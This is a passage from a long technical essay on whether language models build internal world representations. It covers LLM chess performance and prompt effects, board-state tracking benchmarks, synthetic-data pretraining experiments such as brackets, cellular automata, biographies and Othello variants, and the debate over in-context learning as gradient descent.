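| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Text completion | 439 | 16% | 1696 |
| GPT-4 | Chat | 94 | 32% | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat | 30 | 93% | Not estimated |
| text-davinci-003 | Text completion | 52 | 98% | Not estimated |

With illegal moves counted as losses, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 142 points in 439 games (32%), which puts it about 130 rating points below its average opponent. Excluding the games with illegal moves raises its rating to 1743. Acher's overall estimate is 1750 ± 50, which would place it in the top 15% of blitz players on Lichess. The ratings of a weakened Stockfish are rough, and GPT-4's figure is based on only 4.5 points from 94 games, but the gap between the two models is too large for these problems to explain.

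Only 0.3% of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's moves were illegal, but if each move carries that risk, a game of 50 moves has about a 14% chance (1 − 0.997⁵⁰) of containing at least one illegal move.

In 53 of the 70 affected games, the model wrote all or part of "1-0", the notation for a win by White, instead of a move. In six it promoted a pawn without naming the new piece, and in five it started a comment. In the other six, 1.4% of all games, it chose a move that the rules forbid, such as one that jumps over another piece. Nearly all of GPT-4's errors were forbidden moves.

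The model usually wrote "1-0" when it was playing Black and losing. Acher checked 48 of these positions with Stockfish, and in 44 of them White had a forced checkmate or a very large advantage. Although Acher's header had already given the result as "1-0", which indicated a win for White, the model seemed to resign at sensible moments. The header may also have made the model play slightly worse as Black (1671 Elo, compared with 1715 as White).

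Acher also tested the model on unfamiliar positions. The model made an illegal move in only 2 of 73 games that began with ten random moves. Against an opponent that played at random throughout, its only illegal outputs were formatting errors such as incomplete promotions. It won 44 of the 45 games without such errors and drew the other. The model could not have achieved these results by replaying memorised games. An opponent that tries to induce illegal replies, like the one Balogh and Jelasity built, would be a harder test.

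### Chess games in the pretraining data

The simplest explanation is that the model had seen a lot of chess. OpenAI has disclosed little about its training data, but its paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) states in an appendix that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games. The games were move sequences in PGN, the standard format for game records, and OpenAI included only those with players rated 1800 or higher.

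This filter could matter a lot. Karvonen's chess network sometimes played badly because it was imitating weak players, and a model trained on few games by weak players has less bad play to imitate.

Acher's results with a different header are consistent with this. He replaced the players with other elite ones and lowered their ratings from 2885 and 2812 to 2737 and 2612. In games where the model always chose its most probable output, its rating rose only from 1742 to 1752. But both headers describe grandmasters, so we don't know how the model would have played after a header for two beginners.

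The disclosure is about GPT-4, but it is a plausible guess that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had similar data, since the same company trained both. Chess data can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4 had the games and still played at about 1300 in Acher's tests.

Data explains the differences between companies' models better than model size does. In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight had a range of models play Stockfish at its lowest setting. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was the one surprise among mostly poor players. The technology site Dataconomy reports that Llama-3.2-3B lost all 50 of its games, and that Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B were only slightly better. So 70 billion parameters are not enough for good chess, and Karvonen's network played legal chess with only 50 million.

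A test from 2024, *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), found a similar divide between companies on 1,000 puzzles.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.1% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4 | 19.5% | 18.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.2% | 46.4% |

The software developer Simon Willison (2024) argues, in a note on Dynomight's follow-up post *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, that OpenAI's chess data explains why no other company's models had yet shown any skill at chess. This is probably right, but it is an inference from the results, because the other companies' data is not public. The explanation would fail if their data included as many games as OpenAI's.

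### Chat training and the form of the prompt

Acher thinks GPT-4 is weak at chess mainly because it was trained for chat. It was the newer model, and its pretraining data included strong games, so something must have kept it from using those games.

But Carlini notes that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was also trained to follow instructions, so such training does not always destroy chess ability. Instruction training doesn't explain the open models' results either, because Llama-3.1-70B played badly both with and without it. Continuing text instead of chatting is also not enough for a model to play well, since text-davinci-003 does this and made illegal moves in nearly every game.

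The prompts in Acher's comparison also differed. The completion models received a game record to continue, while the chat models received an instruction to act as a top grandmaster, followed by each move in a separate message. The chat format looks much less like the game records in the pretraining data.

Dynomight's follow-up experiments kept the same chat model, GPT-4o, and changed the prompt. Willison reports that the two most helpful changes were including three examples of a game record with a valid next move, and having the model repeat all the previous moves before adding its own. With enough work on the prompt, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. In a game from 19 November 2024 on Lichess (2024), GPT-4o used both changes and beat the older model while playing White, though a single game is weak evidence of which model is stronger.

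Three examples can't teach a model to play chess, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the ability, and the ordinary chat format failed to bring it out. This is better evidence than comparing GPT-4 with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because those two models differ in much more than their prompts.

It is less clear why repeating the moves helps. Repetition turns the conversation back into a game record, so the next move is an ordinary continuation of familiar text. It also gives the network more tokens, and so more computation, before it chooses a move. Having the model repeat an unrelated text of the same length would help distinguish between these two possible explanations.

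The prompt also affected how well earlier chat models played. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes a version of ChatGPT known mainly for its absurd illegal moves. With a suitable prompt, the model played at about 1000 Elo and followed the rules for the first 20 to 30 moves.

Fine-tuning does not necessarily remove a model's sensitivity to prompt format. *Fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* reports that when gpt-3.5-turbo was fine-tuned on chess with two kinds of prompt, performance levelled off at very different points depending on the format. If a fine-tuned web model does worse than a network trained from scratch, the cause may therefore be a format that fits badly with what the web model already learned, a conflict that cannot arise in the network trained from scratch.

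There is less evidence on tokenization. Junkin and Nathanson's Llama could not learn from chess positions until they split the input into single characters. But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well with a tokenizer made for general text, so such a tokenizer doesn't rule out good chess, at least when the input is a game record.

The evidence suggests that most of the ability came from the chess data and that the prompt determined how much of that ability the model showed. Chat training probably also affected this by making the model less likely to continue a list of moves as a game record.

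### Writing out the position

A language model can choose a good move without knowing where all the pieces are, and vice versa. Cooper's PGN2FEN benchmark (2025) directly tests how well a model tracks the position. According to *Chess-World-Model*, a pretrained language model is given a sequence of moves and must produce the exact final position.

The answer has to be in FEN, the row-by-row notation that many of the fine-tuned chess models take as input. A full FEN has five more fields after the board. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6, they are:

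w KQkq - 2 3

The "w" means that White is to move, and "KQkq" means that both players may still castle on either side. The dash means that no pawn can be captured en passant, a special capture available for only one move. The 2 counts the half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the 3 is the number of the next move. Some of these fields depend on the game's history. For example, if a king moves away and comes back, the board looks the same but the player can no longer castle.

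A model might track a chess position correctly but make a mistake when writing it in FEN, the standard text notation for positions. For example, it could miscount a run of empty squares, which FEN records as a digit. *Sydney can play chess and kind of keep track of the board*, a blog post about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, raises this possibility. It also reports that ChatGPT, with the right prompt, was decent at continuing games but not at writing FENs. Perhaps ChatGPT had trouble translating an internal board into FEN, or perhaps it chose moves by rules of thumb that don't require a complete board. Its answers alone can't show which explanation is right. Probing a model's activations could help, but outside researchers can't do this when the activations aren't public.

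*Chess-World-Model* describes a related but less strict test that compares the legal moves available in the model's position with those in the true one. This test doesn't penalize a wrong move counter, but it can heavily penalize a misplaced queen, which can change many of the legal moves.

Accuracy also depends on which games are used for testing. The networks in *Chess-World-Model* learned from scratch to give the full position after every move. Those with roughly 17 to 21 million parameters got 99.85% to 99.94% of positions exactly right in human games, but only 92.51% to 98.06% in random legal games of the same length. In human games, a web-trained model can also recall positions it has seen, because websites and books often print those that arise from popular openings. Random games would make such recall much harder.

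### A board in text and a board in activations

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can solve Cooper's task in another way. They can write down the position after each move and update it step by step. If s is the position and m the move, each step is

sₜ = U(sₜ₋₁, mₜ)

where U is the rule for updating the board. This is a fairly easy step, because the previous position is in the text and most moves change only two squares. A model that has to answer at once can't write anything down. It must get from the whole list of moves to the position within a fixed number of layers.

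When a model updates the board position in text, an early mistake carries over into every later position. If each update is right with probability p and the model never corrects itself, the position after t half-moves is right with probability pᵗ. After 80 half-moves, that probability is 45% when p is 99% and 92% when p is 99.9%.

Othello-GPT and Karvonen's network, both trained from scratch, only output moves, so any board they use must be in their activations. A reasoning model could write every position perfectly and still be poor at tracking the board internally. Reliably updating a written board is useful, but it is a different ability, which matters when comparing reasoning models with these networks.

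Probing such a model after it has written the board would not help, because the probe could recover the piece positions from that text. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to probe the activations at the end of the move list, before the model writes anything else, or require an immediate answer. Dynomight's trick of repeating the moves is an intermediate case. It adds text but no board, so the model still has to work out the position in its activations.

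Chess tests vary in how much of this work they leave to the model:

| What the model receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|
| Moves only, immediate answer | Work out the position internally, apply the rules, choose a move |
| Moves only, with written reasoning | The same, but it can keep the position in text |
| The position | Apply the rules, choose a move |
| The position and the legal moves | Choose a move |

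A model's Elo rating combines all these abilities. The rating is much better evidence of state tracking when the model plays from the moves alone, as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did, than when the test supplies the board.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's data science platform, launched its Game Arena with a chess tournament between language models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final. According to The Spectator, the models played sound openings and then blundered, as one would expect if they had learned common openings from text but were much weaker in new positions.

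*LLM CHESS* (2025) lets models look up the current board and a list of legal moves. Reasoning models did clearly better than the others. Since every model had this access, their advantage probably comes mostly from choosing better moves and following the test's procedure rather than from remembering the board. *ChessArena* (2025) is more informative about state tracking because it includes a blindfold mode and reports the share of legal moves in each mode.

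Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) gives the model a chess position in FEN notation, and the model must find the single best move. The model may write up to a million tokens, but its only tool submits the answer, so it can't consult a chess engine. Each of the 100 positions comes from a new game that began with six random moves by each side, so the model is unlikely to be recalling it from the web.

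When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles. Five people each tried a random sample of 20 that was slightly harder than the full set. The two best, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75%, and a player rated 1700 solved 47%. AI models have improved a great deal in the year since, so the 40% figure is probably out of date.

Full games were difficult for the models of that time too. In *LLMs vs Chess*, Ozsvald (January 2026) reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, GLM 4.7 and a DeepSeek model had each lost all six of their games against Stockfish at level 0. Six games are too few to estimate a rating precisely. Ignoring draws, a player rated 240 points below Stockfish at that level would win about 20% of games, and would lose all six about a quarter of the time.

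*ChessBench*, a July 2026 report written by Anthropic's Claude, rates the best general-purpose model at 1149. It attributes the weak play to a failure to keep an adequate internal model of the board. As evidence, it reports that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8% to 73%.

The list of legal moves spares the model from both tracking the pieces and applying the rules, so the improvement could come from either. A better test would supply the position without the legal moves. Even with the list, 27% of the moves were illegal. Losing track of the pieces can't explain these, because the model only had to copy an entry. Some of the failures must come from the format or from not following instructions, and the same problems may have contributed to the original 8%.

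The drop in rating from 1750 in 2023 to 1149 in 2026 does not show that language models have become worse at representing a chessboard, because the prompts and opponents were different. Dynomight's experiments show that changing the prompt alone can greatly affect how well a model plays. Companies have also released stronger models since July 2026.

A language model can reach much higher ratings with a chess engine attached. In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, a model with 4 billion parameters and a rating of 2697. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) explains that Queen processes the position with a built-in network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The language model turns that network's output into a move and an explanation.

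Queen's engine network has a rating of 2987 by itself. Without the engine, the language model lost all 32 of its games and received a rating of 514. That rating probably understates what the language model could have learned alone, since its training had taught it to rely on the engine. But Queen's grandmaster-level play is not evidence that the language model learned to represent the board.

### Web text that already contains the game

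The legality of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's moves is better evidence of a world representation than its rating is. The model made illegal moves in only six of 439 games against Stockfish, some of which lasted well over 100 moves, and it coped with random openings. This is hard to explain unless it encodes at least much of the position. Karvonen found such an encoding by probing a much smaller network trained on the same kind of text. But nobody has published similar probes of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so the form of its representation is unknown.

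The chess play of GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct does not show that they learned chess from ordinary language. Game records are data from a synthetic world. GPT-4 had such data mixed into its pretraining, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct probably did too. Li and colleagues had proposed studying models of roughly this kind as the next step after Othello-GPT.

The web also contains discussions of chess, as well as lists of moves. The training data for *ChessArena* draws on an earlier open collection, ChessGPT, which includes conversations about the rules and tactics of chess. This kind of text connects moves with descriptions of the position, such as "the knight on f3 is pinned". A network trained only on move transcripts doesn't see these descriptions, so it might learn to encode the board differently.

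For chess, the lower left cell of the two-by-two table is therefore not a clean control. Suppose that probes read the board accurately from a web-pretrained model and that fine-tuning on more games adds almost nothing. The model would have learned to track the board from games in its pretraining data, so the result would not show that language had taught it to do so. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* similarly reports that the models OpenAI fine-tuned on chess puzzles were already a strong baseline before fine-tuning, because they had seen chess games in pretraining.

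This problem affects the Othello comparisons by Yuan and Søgaard less, because every move was a new token. For chess, the cleanest control would be to pretrain the same model twice, once on web text that includes chess games and positions and once on the same text with them removed. It would take less compute to invent a chess variant with new rules and test existing models on it, since no web page could contain its games.

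## Synthetic data placed before, within or late in pretraining

Researchers have pretrained networks with and without several other kinds of synthetic data. Some put the synthetic data before the web text, some mix it in, and some add it after most of the web training. The control is usually a network trained only on the web text.

### Brackets before web text

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained Pythia models with 160 million parameters first on an artificial language and then on about 665 million tokens of web text. Three of the four languages they tested consist of brackets, and every opening bracket must have a matching closing bracket later. Each of these three languages is a small synthetic world whose state is the brackets currently open.

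| First stage | Example | What the network has to track | Final loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of bracket | ((())) | One count | 3.760 |
| Many types, nested | ([{}]) | The open brackets, in order | 3.743 |
| Many types, free to cross | ([{])} | One count per type | 3.741 |
| Copying | 123123 | The whole first half | 3.792 |
| Random integers | – | Nothing | 3.798 |
| Other web text | – | – | 3.754 |
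| None | – | – | 3.780 |

The languages differ in how much information a network has to store. Suppose a string begins with 100 opening brackets, each round or square. If the brackets must nest, only one ending is correct, so the network has to store the type of every bracket in order, which takes 100 bits. If they may cross, it only has to store how many are round, a number between 0 and 100, which takes less than 7 bits. Hu and colleagues expected crossing brackets to transfer best, because they resemble the structure of sentences and a transformer can track them by counting.

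Crossing brackets came first, but their lead of 0.002 over nested ones is far smaller than the margin of error of about 0.015. They were more clearly ahead in efficiency, working best after 500 training steps (about 30 million tokens), while nested brackets needed about 1,000. Training on brackets beyond the best point made the network worse at web text. Random strings also made it worse, so the benefit does not come from just any warm-up.

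Hu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a one-billion-parameter Pythia. The control trained on 1.63 billion tokens of web text. The network that started with brackets reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens, including about 0.03 billion of brackets, a saving of 33%. Both runs are short for a network of this size, for which a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter gives 20 billion tokens. The saving could shrink over a longer run.

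To test whether the network keeps using what it learned from brackets, the researchers identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for predicting them. After the web training, they switched off the other half. The network predicted web text and judged grammar better with only the bracket heads than with only the other half or a random half, but worse than with all its heads.

The heads that handled brackets became important for English, but they may do a different job there. Hu and colleagues did not probe the network for the open brackets at either stage, or transplant activations between networks as Prakash and colleagues did in the boxes experiments.

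### Automata and simple algorithms

A cellular automaton, such as Conway's Game of Life, is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to its neighbours. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 by 12 grids with ten possible states per cell. A small random neural network supplies a new rule for each sequence. The transformer reads one grid after another, with each two-by-two block as a token, and has to infer the rule from the earlier grids.

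With automata, the board is in the input and the rule is hidden, whereas in Othello the rules never change and the network has to work out the board. So if automata help a network learn language, they probably don't do so by teaching it to track a hidden state.

Training on automata or brackets before web text helps. After 164 million tokens of automata, a network with 1.6 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 13.82 on web text, compared with 14.66 for the control. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the network is choosing between.) Brackets lowered it to 14.36, while an equal amount of ordinary text made no difference. The gain persisted with longer training, and a network with 3 billion parameters was still about 6% better than its control after 98 billion tokens of web text. Improvements on reasoning tests were small. Accuracy on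 school mathematics problems rose from 3.8% to 4.4% with one attempt each.

A very small amount of synthetic data can reduce how much web text a network needs to reach a given loss. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic data with simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or removing its duplicates. A network trained on 2.1 million tokens of this data, about 0.3% of the size of the web dataset, matched the control's loss using 55% of the web text.

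Tests on two-layer networks suggest that networks learn something specific from each algorithm. Training on brackets first raised accuracy at looking up a value in a long list from about 10% to 98%. Training first on Rule 110, a one-dimensional cellular automaton, raised accuracy on addition with reversed digits from 76.4% to 91.0%. The benefit disappeared when the tokens were shuffled within each training sequence, and also when the trained weights were shuffled within each layer. Shuffling the weights preserves their scale, so better scale alone can't explain the benefit.

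The two groups disagree about which layers store the benefit. Lee and colleagues reset parts of the network to random values before the web training, and lost the most benefit when they reset the attention layers. For web text, keeping the MLP layers did harm. Jiang and colleagues found that attention layers matter most for pure code, but that MLP layers matter more for natural language. When they transferred only the MLP layers, the network needed 42% of the web text instead of 55%. The two groups used quite different synthetic data and network sizes, and nobody has tried both kinds of data in one set-up, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement.

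Lee and colleagues also found that, after the automata stage, a network had 22 times as many induction-like attention heads as one with random weights. In a sequence such as A B … A, an induction head attends from the second A to the B that followed the first, which helps the network predict another B. They made this comparison before any web training, and networks can also learn such heads from text. A more telling difference remained after web training. The control attended widely in its early layers and narrowly in its late ones, while the network that had started with automata did the opposite. Two networks trained on the same text can therefore process it quite differently because of a brief earlier stage.

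Neither group probed the final networks for an automaton's grid or a list's contents. Both groups discarded the token embeddings from the synthetic stage before training on web text, so the final networks can no longer take the synthetic data as input, even if their inner layers could still process it. An experimenter would have to restore the old embeddings before probing.

### Questions mixed in or added afterwards

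Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, compared mixing synthetic data into pretraining with adding it later. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a short biography of each, with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. The facts about these people never change, so the model has no state to track, but they are all known exactly.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained the networks on everyone's biography, plus questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested the networks on the other half, whose facts had appeared only in biographies. When the questions were part of pretraining, the network answered 86.6% correctly. A companion paper on manipulating knowledge, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports only 9.7% for networks trained on the biographies first and the questions afterwards. Larger networks and longer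 training did not solve the problem.

Adding the questions afterwards gave over 96.6% accuracy when the biographies were more varied, with five differently worded versions per person and the sentences in random order. Allen-Zhu and Li used nearly linear probes to find out why. In networks trained on varied biographies, they could read a person's details from the activations at the person's name, which is where a question about that person starts. With only one biography per person, the information was spread over the other words of the text, and the network could reproduce the biography but not use it to answer questions.

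A similar problem could affect games. A model that has seen chess only as lists of moves might continue those lists well but be unable to answer questions about the position, no matter how much it is later trained on such questions.

The study covers internal representations as well as performance, but every network was trained from random weights without any web text. In the mixed runs, four out of five entries were questions, whereas synthetic data would make up a much smaller share of a web corpus.

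### How small a share is too small

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed similar synthetic biographies into real web text and varied their share. They trained a network with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, which included many repetitions of 320,000 biographies.

| Share of biographies | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
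| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

These are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of at most about 3 points. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the network recalled almost nothing even after 512 billion tokens of training, which included each biography about 3,000 times.

Their explanation is that a network has limited capacity and uses it where it lowers the overall loss most. Let r be the share of biographies and M the network's capacity, and suppose that its loss on web text follows C + A·M^(−α). One more unit of capacity spent on biographies lowers the overall loss by r·p, where p is how often each fact comes up within the biographies. Spent on web text, the same unit lowers it by (1 − r)·A·α·M^(−α−1). The facts are worth learning only if

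r·p > (1 − r)·A·α·M^(−α−1)

For small r, the threshold share is therefore proportional to 1/(p·M^(α+1)). Gu and colleagues measured α at about 0.283, so a network ten times as large should learn facts that appear about 19 times less often. In their experiments, the factor was about 14.

The formula also predicts that removing data can help, because each remaining fact then appears more often. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies, even when they made up 30% of its training data. When Gu and colleagues kept a random half of the biographies, accuracy rose to 37.5%.

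These experiments measured only accuracy and loss, so they don't show whether a network below the threshold had encoded anything it could not recall. A network trained on web text alone served as the control for general ability.

Othello games would make up a small share of a web pretraining mixture. Chawla and colleagues generated 20 million games for each of their Othello variants. Each game has up to 60 moves, so with one token per move, the games for one variant come to at most 1.2 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu, the web corpus in the biography experiments, has over a trillion tokens, so one copy of the games would make up about 0.12% of the mixture. The 132,588 championship games in the collection that Yuan and Søgaard used would make up less than 0.001%.

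To make up 25% of the training data alongside a trillion tokens of web text, the larger collection would have to fill 333 billion tokens, and the network would train on each game about 280 times. Networks trained from scratch do get this much repetition. Chawla and colleagues made 250 passes over their games, although they note that training converged well before the end. A web-trained model that fails to encode a board may have had too little training on the game.

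A game may need less than a quarter of the corpus, because the same few rules apply in all 20 million games, whereas every biography is a separate set of facts. Gu and colleagues also tested a task with a general rule, finding the largest of 30 numbers. The examples made up less than 0.02% of a mathematical corpus, which was half of the training data. Yet the 70-million-parameter network got 60% of new lists right after fewer than 3,500 distinct examples. This task also had a threshold, but it was far lower than the one for biographies. Tracking an Othello board is much harder than finding a maximum, so the threshold for a game could lie anywhere between the two.

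### Several games in one network

A web corpus contains many games and notations, so a model that learns from it has to keep their rules separate. Chawla and colleagues studied this on a small scale by training networks on equal numbers of games from two Othello variants. These networks were nearly as good as networks trained on a single variant. On ordinary Othello, a network that had also learned a close variant scored 0.991, compared with 0.995 for one trained only on that game, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

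In the close variant, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour. If a move traps a line of four discs, ordinary Othello flips all of them, while the variant leaves the middle two alone. The same list of moves can therefore be legal in both games and lead to different boards.

The network largely used one board representation for both games rather than keeping two. The probe directions for the two games were almost identical, and differed mainly on squares where the rules tend to disagree. In the last layer, the probability that a square differs between the games explained 95% of the variation in how much its two representations differed.

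A small circuit determines which game's rules the network applies. The MLP in the fourth layer marks the squares where the boards differ, and one attention head in the fifth layer passes this signal on. Chawla and colleagues tested the circuit on openings that fit both games. Ordinary Othello's moves received 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in only one game. This share rose to 68% when they pushed the circuit towards ordinary Othello and fell to 1% when they pushed it towards the variant. Doing the same to a different head in the fifth layer had no effect.

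The network did not represent both boards when the games were less alike. In the variant where trapped discs disappear, random games soon include moves that are illegal under the ordinary rules. Only about 19 in 20 million such games would still be legal in both after ten moves. On longer sequences that are legal in both, probes could read 99% of the squares on the ordinary board but only about 67% on the variant's. Representing a second board for such rare cases would hardly have lowered the network's loss.

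A web-trained model might likewise treat a rare game as a common one with a similar opening. But Chawla and colleagues trained these networks on equal amounts of two closely related games, with no web text, and trained each network only once. Their results don't show what happens to a board representation when games make up a thousandth of the data.

### Late training and the protection of earlier skills

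A model given synthetic data late in pretraining can lose skills it has already learned. Gu and colleagues continued training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on its original corpus mixed with biographies from Wikipedia. When biographies made up 20% of the mix, the model's loss on general text rose so much that they stopped the run after 20 billion tokens.

Karvonen also mixed in old text as protection when he fine-tuned GPT-2 on chess. Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023) used a different form of protection in *Language Models Meet World Models*, where they fine-tuned web-pretrained models such as GPT-J on text from VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities. The training tasks included planning an activity and tracking where objects had gone.

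Their protection, elastic weight consolidation, makes it costly to change weights that matter for the old skills. For each weight θᵢ, with the value θᵢ* after pretraining, it adds a penalty to the loss:

λ · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Fᵢ, the average squared slope of the log-probability with respect to θᵢ, estimates how sensitive the model's predictions on ordinary text are to that weight. The constant λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. If one weight has an F of 100 and another an F of 1, moving the first by 0.1 adds the same penalty as moving the second by 1, so fine-tuning will mostly change the second. Xiang and colleagues combined this penalty with LoRA, where θᵢ − θᵢ* is the corresponding entry of the added matrix BA.

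The penalty could affect what a probe finds. It discourages changes to the weights that language depends on most, so it might make a model less likely to adapt its existing way of tracking objects to the simulator. Xiang and colleagues evaluated task performance and how well models retained their language ability. They did not examine internal representations or train a network from scratch on the simulator.

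Meta's Code World Model (2025) uses late synthetic data on a much larger scale. Between general pretraining and instruction tuning, this 32-billion-parameter model trained on records of the values of variables in Python programs as they run. For the lines "x = 3" and "x = x + 4", the record gives x as 3 and then 7. The model learns to predict these values, so its training target includes the state of the world as well as the actions. But the state is also written in the text, as when a chess model writes out the board, so good predictions are weak evidence that the model tracks state in its activations. Meta's evaluation likewise measures performance, and it doesn't include a counterpart trained from scratch on the program records.

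### Predicting the state before reinforcement learning

Gupta, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained small networks whose input gives the colours of a scrambled Rubik's Cube and then a list of moves, but not the positions in between. Some networks learned only to predict the moves of a shortest solution. Others first learned to predict the colour of every square after each of a series of random moves. A third group learned to predict moves and colours together.

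All the networks then went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded solving the cube. The table shows the share of standard 3×3×3 cubes solved within three moves of the shortest solution, averaged over five seeds. The middle column shows the results when the same networks got more of their original training instead.

| Training | First half of the data | More of the same training | Reinforcement learning |
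|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Colours first, then moves | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Both together | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

Learning the colours improved the networks' performance before reinforcement learning and increased their gains from it. The networks that learned the colours first had extra training data, which could explain part of their lead. The networks that learned the colours and moves together used the same cubes and solutions as the moves-only networks, so their lead must come from the additional training target.

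Gupta and colleagues also examined the networks' activations. Linear probes recovered the hidden cube more accurately from the networks trained on colours than from the control, which was trained only on moves. When the researchers replaced the encoded cube with another one, the networks trained on colours also produced a good move for the new cube more often than the control did. All the networks started from random weights, and none was trained on web text.

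They then varied the amount of colour training and kept the later stages fixed. Across 41 networks for the smaller 2×2×2 cube, the correlation between probe accuracy and the improvement from reinforcement learning was 0.80. For the standard cube it was 0.35, but rose to 0.84 when they left out the networks with the lowest probe accuracy. More colour training raises both quantities, so the improvement could have come from something else the networks learned in that stage rather than from the better representation.

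On the smaller cube, networks with no colour training and a short course on moves solved about 0.01% of test cubes, and reinforcement learning left this unchanged because there were almost no successes to reward. With the most colour training, the network solved 12.9% after the same short course, and reinforcement learning raised this to 37.7%. When the same data had to be divided between colour and move training, the best split after five passes gave colour training only an eighth. Larger shares left the network too few solutions to learn from.

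## What each training design can show about web-trained models

People often cite Othello-GPT to support a claim about web-trained models. That inference takes several steps, and which step is doubtful depends on the training design.

### From scratch

The argument from Othello-GPT goes like this:

1. A transformer that started from random weights and learned only to predict moves encodes the board and uses that encoding.
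2. Next-token prediction can therefore produce a world representation in this architecture.
3. Web-trained models have a similar architecture and also learn by next-token prediction.
4. Encoding the worlds that web text describes helps with predicting that text as much as encoding the board helps with predicting moves.
5. Web-trained models therefore encode those worlds too.

Step 4 is the least certain. All of Othello-GPT's training games followed the same rules, and nearly every prediction depended on the board. Web text, by contrast, describes many worlds, usually incompletely, and a model can often guess the next word from the phrasing alone. Without step 4, the argument stops at step 2. That refutes the view that next-token prediction can teach a network only correlations between tokens, but it doesn't establish what web training teaches.

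### A precedent from in-context learning

Researchers have argued about a similar step in work on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, a language model shown a few film reviews labelled positive or negative can label the next one without any change to its weights. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues proposed that transformers do this by running gradient descent, the usual training procedure, inside their layers. They worked out weights that make one layer carry out one step of gradient descent on a regression problem, then trained small transformers on such problems and found that the learned weights matched.

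Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that this shows only that some transformer weights can implement gradient descent. (They are not the group behind the chess pretraining experiments.) Whether the weights that come from pretraining on natural text do so is a separate question, and they gave several reasons for doubt:

- The small transformers trained on sequences of the form x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), from the same family of problems used to test them. A web corpus does not consist of such sequences.
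- At the size of Meta's LLaMA-7B, the hand-built solution needs some weight matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros. LLaMA's real matrices are much less sparse.
- Standard gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. LLaMA's answers change when the examples in the prompt appear in a different order.

They also gave LLaMA up to eight examples of a text-classification task, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. The two methods produced clearly different accuracies and different lists of probable next tokens.

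Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, replied that gradient descent does depend on the order of the examples if it processes them one at a time. This answers the argument in principle, but the published version of the objection also reports that LLaMA's in-context learning was much more sensitive to order than two such variants of gradient descent.

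An experiment by Deutch and colleagues weakened the case that web-trained models learn from prompts by something like gradient descent. An earlier study had found that putting examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on those examples change a pretrained model's activations in similar directions. They repeated the comparison with untrained networks, which cannot learn from a prompt, and found about the same similarity. On one set of film reviews, the similarity score was 0.09 for the untrained network and 0.05 for the pretrained one. A second measure, based on attention patterns, showed higher similarity in the pretrained model on some datasets but not on others.

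A later reply comes from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. They prove that examples in a prompt have exactly the same effect on a transformer block's output as a small change to its weights. Let a be the attention layer's output without the examples and a + δ its output with them, and let W be the next weight matrix. Then

W(a + δ) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

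*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the architectures of Llama and Gemma, which addresses the complaint that earlier theory covered only simplified transformers. But the equation holds for random weights as well as trained ones, so it can't show what a model has learned from web training. The weight update ΔW also changes with each new question, unlike the update from ordinary fine-tuning. When Dherin and colleagues compared their updates with real fine-tuning, they used transformers trained on linear regression, so they didn't test the comparison on web-trained models.

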